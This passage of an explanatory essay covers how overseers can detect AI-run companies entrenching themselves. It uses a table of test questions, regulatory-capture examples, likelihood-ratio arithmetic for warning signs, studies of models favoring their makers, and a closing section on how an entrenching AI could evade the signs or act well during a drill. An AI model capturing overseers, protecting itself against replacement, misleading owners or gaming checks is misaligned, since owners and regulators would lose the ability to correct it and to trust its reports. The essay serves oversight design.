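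| Can the overseer undo the result? | A lasting loss of control | Many good investments are permanent |
| Would it make business sense if this AI were about to be replaced? | An AI protecting its position | The owners may have good reasons to keep this AI |
| Does it stop when someone with authority says so? | An AI that no longer accepts correction | The AI may stop in public and continue through others |

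Mona's misleading emails, which continued after Andon Labs objected, fail the questions about openness and stopping. But the emails were meant to get an alcohol license, not to weaken the licensing officials, so failing those two questions doesn't prove entrenchment.

A change in policy can also remove an overseer. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets regulation weakened instead of getting rules that keep out competitors. They mention two federal banking agencies that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The rulings were formally about which laws applied, but they also removed the states as overseers of those banks' mortgages. An AI-run company that campaigns for one national rule may have a good argument about cost, but the overseer should also ask who would enforce the new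 rule and with what staff.

The question about replacement comes from Shleifer and Vishny (1989). *Management Entrenchment* describes how managers protect themselves by making investments that make them costly to replace. Such investments are worth more under the current manager than under the next-best one, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Entrenchment Through Discretion over M&A Contractual Provisions* (2019) explains.

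Suppose a care-home AI can spend $1 million on either of two projects. New call buttons would save $1.5 million a year whoever runs the homes. A scheduling system that only this AI can fully operate would save $1.8 million a year, but just $200,000 under any other manager. The scheduling system looks better in the accounts, but it would raise the cost of replacing the AI by $1.6 million a year. If the AI recommends the system without mentioning that added cost, the owners should worry.

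Whether an AI manager's political campaign looks self-serving depends on who would replace the manager. If a human were about to take over anyway, a campaign against a bill requiring human managers would be pointless, so it would look self-serving. If another developer's AI were about to take over, the same campaign would still save the owners money. Comparing the manager with another AI is therefore the better test of whether it is protecting itself, while comparing it with a human shows whether the owners are protecting their use of AI.

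### How much a sign should change an overseer's mind

A sign's likelihood ratio is how much more often it appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. To update a belief, an overseer multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI-run organizations, or 2%, are entrenching themselves, and that a sign such as a sudden rise in lobbying appears in 60% of those 20 and 20% of the other 980. The sign then appears in 12 entrenching organizations and 196 others, so an organization that shows it has a 12 in 208 chance, or about 6%, of entrenching itself.

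If an organization shows three such signs, and they are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and the probability reaches about 36%. A single rare sign can raise the probability by a similar amount. If 30% of entrenching organizations and 1% of others hid a campaign from their owners, the ratio for this sign would be 30, and seeing it would raise the probability from 2% to about 38%. However, 14 of the 20 entrenching organizations would not show this sign, so its absence would be only mildly reassuring.

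Common signs of entrenchment are rarely independent. A single bill that threatens a company's business could lead it to lobby more than it used to, spend more than its size and industry explain, and attack its critics. If each sign after the first has a ratio of only 1.5 once the overseer knows about the earlier ones, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 6.75, and the probability is about 12%, compared with 36% if the signs were independent. If the second and third signs always follow from the first, the probability stays at the 6% given by the first sign alone.

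How much lobbying counts as evidence of entrenchment also depends on the comparison group. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* covers companies of which 78% had lobbied at some point. Among companies like these, even if every entrenching organization lobbied, a history of lobbying would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.78, or about 1.3, which would raise a 2% probability to about 2.5%. Only 6.2% of the listed firms that Kerr and colleagues studied lobbied in a given year, so an analyst who used them as the comparison could get a ratio as high as 16 and a probability of about 25%. A large, heavily regulated care-home chain should be compared with similar chains over the same period.

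How sure an overseer needs to be of entrenchment depends on what it plans to do next. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and always detects entrenchment, and early detection saves $1 million. The audit is worthwhile if the probability of entrenchment is above 5%, so one ordinary sign is enough. If replacing the AI costs $800,000 and brings the same benefit, the probability should be above 80%, and even three independent signs would not justify replacement. All these ratios are invented, because nobody has a sample of entrenching AI-run organizations from which to measure real ones.

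### Hard cases

Suppose a care-home chain's AI offers a university $5 million for a laboratory that will audit AI managers. The owners approve and the university announces the gift. Few organizations can test advanced AI, so the laboratory could be very useful. But the chain would be paying a future overseer, and Birhane and colleagues count research funding as a mechanism of capture because earlier studies found that industry money had shaped scientific conclusions. A permanent gift would be safer than one the chain can cancel each year, because the chain could cancel the money to punish a critical report. The university should also choose the laboratory's director, publish without the chain's approval and let someone else audit the chain.

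A company may also lobby for stricter rules that its rivals can't meet. If every care home had to install $200,000 of sensors, a large chain could afford it and many small homes would close. The rule might still make residents safer. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust standard after they had paid to meet it, and Carpenter and Moss criticize an economist for attributing this to self-interest. The standard might also have lasted because the public supported it or because US rules are hard to change. Ball notes that large technology firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage rather than seeking new barriers against competitors. Such lobbying mainly harms competitors. It becomes entrenchment when the chain is so dominant that the state can't close it because the residents would have nowhere to go.

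Almost any company would fight a law that would close it, whether a person or an AI managed it, so the fight is little evidence about the AI. If the company wins, it avoids being shut down, which is entrenchment by effect. But the company had a right to argue its case, and the legislature could still pass the law next year. It would be much more worrying if the company also tried to take away the legislature's power to pass such a law, or threatened individual legislators.

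Sometimes the owners themselves order the capture of an overseer. If FirstEnergy had been AI-run and its owners had ordered the payments to Householder, the AI would have passed the questions about approval and replacement, and it would have stopped when the owners told it to. Those questions only test whether the owners control the AI, so a regulator should give them little weight when the owners are suspected of corrupting an overseer who answers to someone else. The useful questions would be whether the payments were public and whether the overseer could undo the result.

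The last case is an AI that recommends its own supplier as its auditor. AI models may favor their makers without any plan to escape oversight, even though such a recommendation looks terrible. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 kinds of programming task that several companies' services could handle. They compared ten models with ties to one of those companies against three without such ties. Six of the ten chose the related company's services significantly more often than the unrelated models did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, at 18.8 percentage points, which grew to 39.2 points when the model worked as an agent on a larger project. If its first file used a Google service, so did about 90% of the later files, even though they did unrelated jobs. Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce the favoritism.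 Catal and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence of intent.

Models also differ in whether they favor their own developer's models when delegating. According to *DecisionBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed work to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, although in only 52 cases. Anthropic's models showed no preference for their own family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance would predict.

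An ordinary AI's innocent bias toward its supplier makes recommending that supplier a weaker sign of entrenchment. Suppose an AI must recommend one of five equally good auditors, one of which is its supplier, and an entrenching AI would choose the supplier 90% of the time. If an ordinary AI had no bias, it would choose the supplier 20% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be 4.5. If bias raised that rate to 50%, the ratio would be only 1.8.

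The owners should still reject the recommendation, because the supplier's AI might be too lenient toward a model from its own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four AI judges gave relatively higher scores to customer service agents from their own model family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no such effect after putting the judges' names on cybersecurity plans written by other models. Both results could be right if judges respond to a familiar style and not to a name. In that case, hiding the author's name would not make an audit fair.

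The owners could also test the manager by swapping the suppliers' names on otherwise identical proposals, or by telling a copy of the AI that a different company made it. A recommendation that changes with the AI's supposed maker is not based on the quality of the audit. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company matched the identity the researchers had given them, even when both the model and the company were fictional.

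### When the organization knows the signs

An AI manager could read a list like this one and avoid everything on it. Suppose a rise in lobbying used to appear in 60% of entrenching organizations and 20% of others. If the entrenching ones start spreading their spending over several years, the first figure might fall to 25%. The likelihood ratio would drop from 3 to 1.25, and an overseer who still used the old ratio would be investigating mostly honest organizations. If many companies use copies of one AI, they might all adopt this tactic at once.

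Overseers can make some signs harder to avoid. Mehta argues that measures based on recent history are harder to game than fixed thresholds. A running yearly total, for instance, would expose an AI that kept each payment to a trade association just below the amount that requires approval. An agency could also keep some of its checks secret, but then an honest company couldn't contest a sign it didn't know about.

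The signs that stay reliable longest are those that an entrenching organization would find expensive to fake. For instance, a state could offer less frequent inspections, worth $500,000, to any AI-run chain that lets an outside human manager run it for a week with full access to its records. If the week costs every chain $100,000 in lost efficiency, an honest chain would gain $400,000 by accepting. An AI hiding a campaign worth $2 million to it, with a 50% chance of being found out, would face an expected cost of $1.1 million and should refuse.

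The offer distinguishes an entrenching AI from an honest one only if the human is good at uncovering entrenchment. If the chance of discovery were below 20%, the entrenching AI would also accept and gain a reputation for honesty. Some honest chains would refuse, perhaps to protect residents' privacy, so a refusal should lead to an audit, not a penalty. The handover also has to be real, because an AI that recognizes a drill could behave well for a week and then carry on as before.
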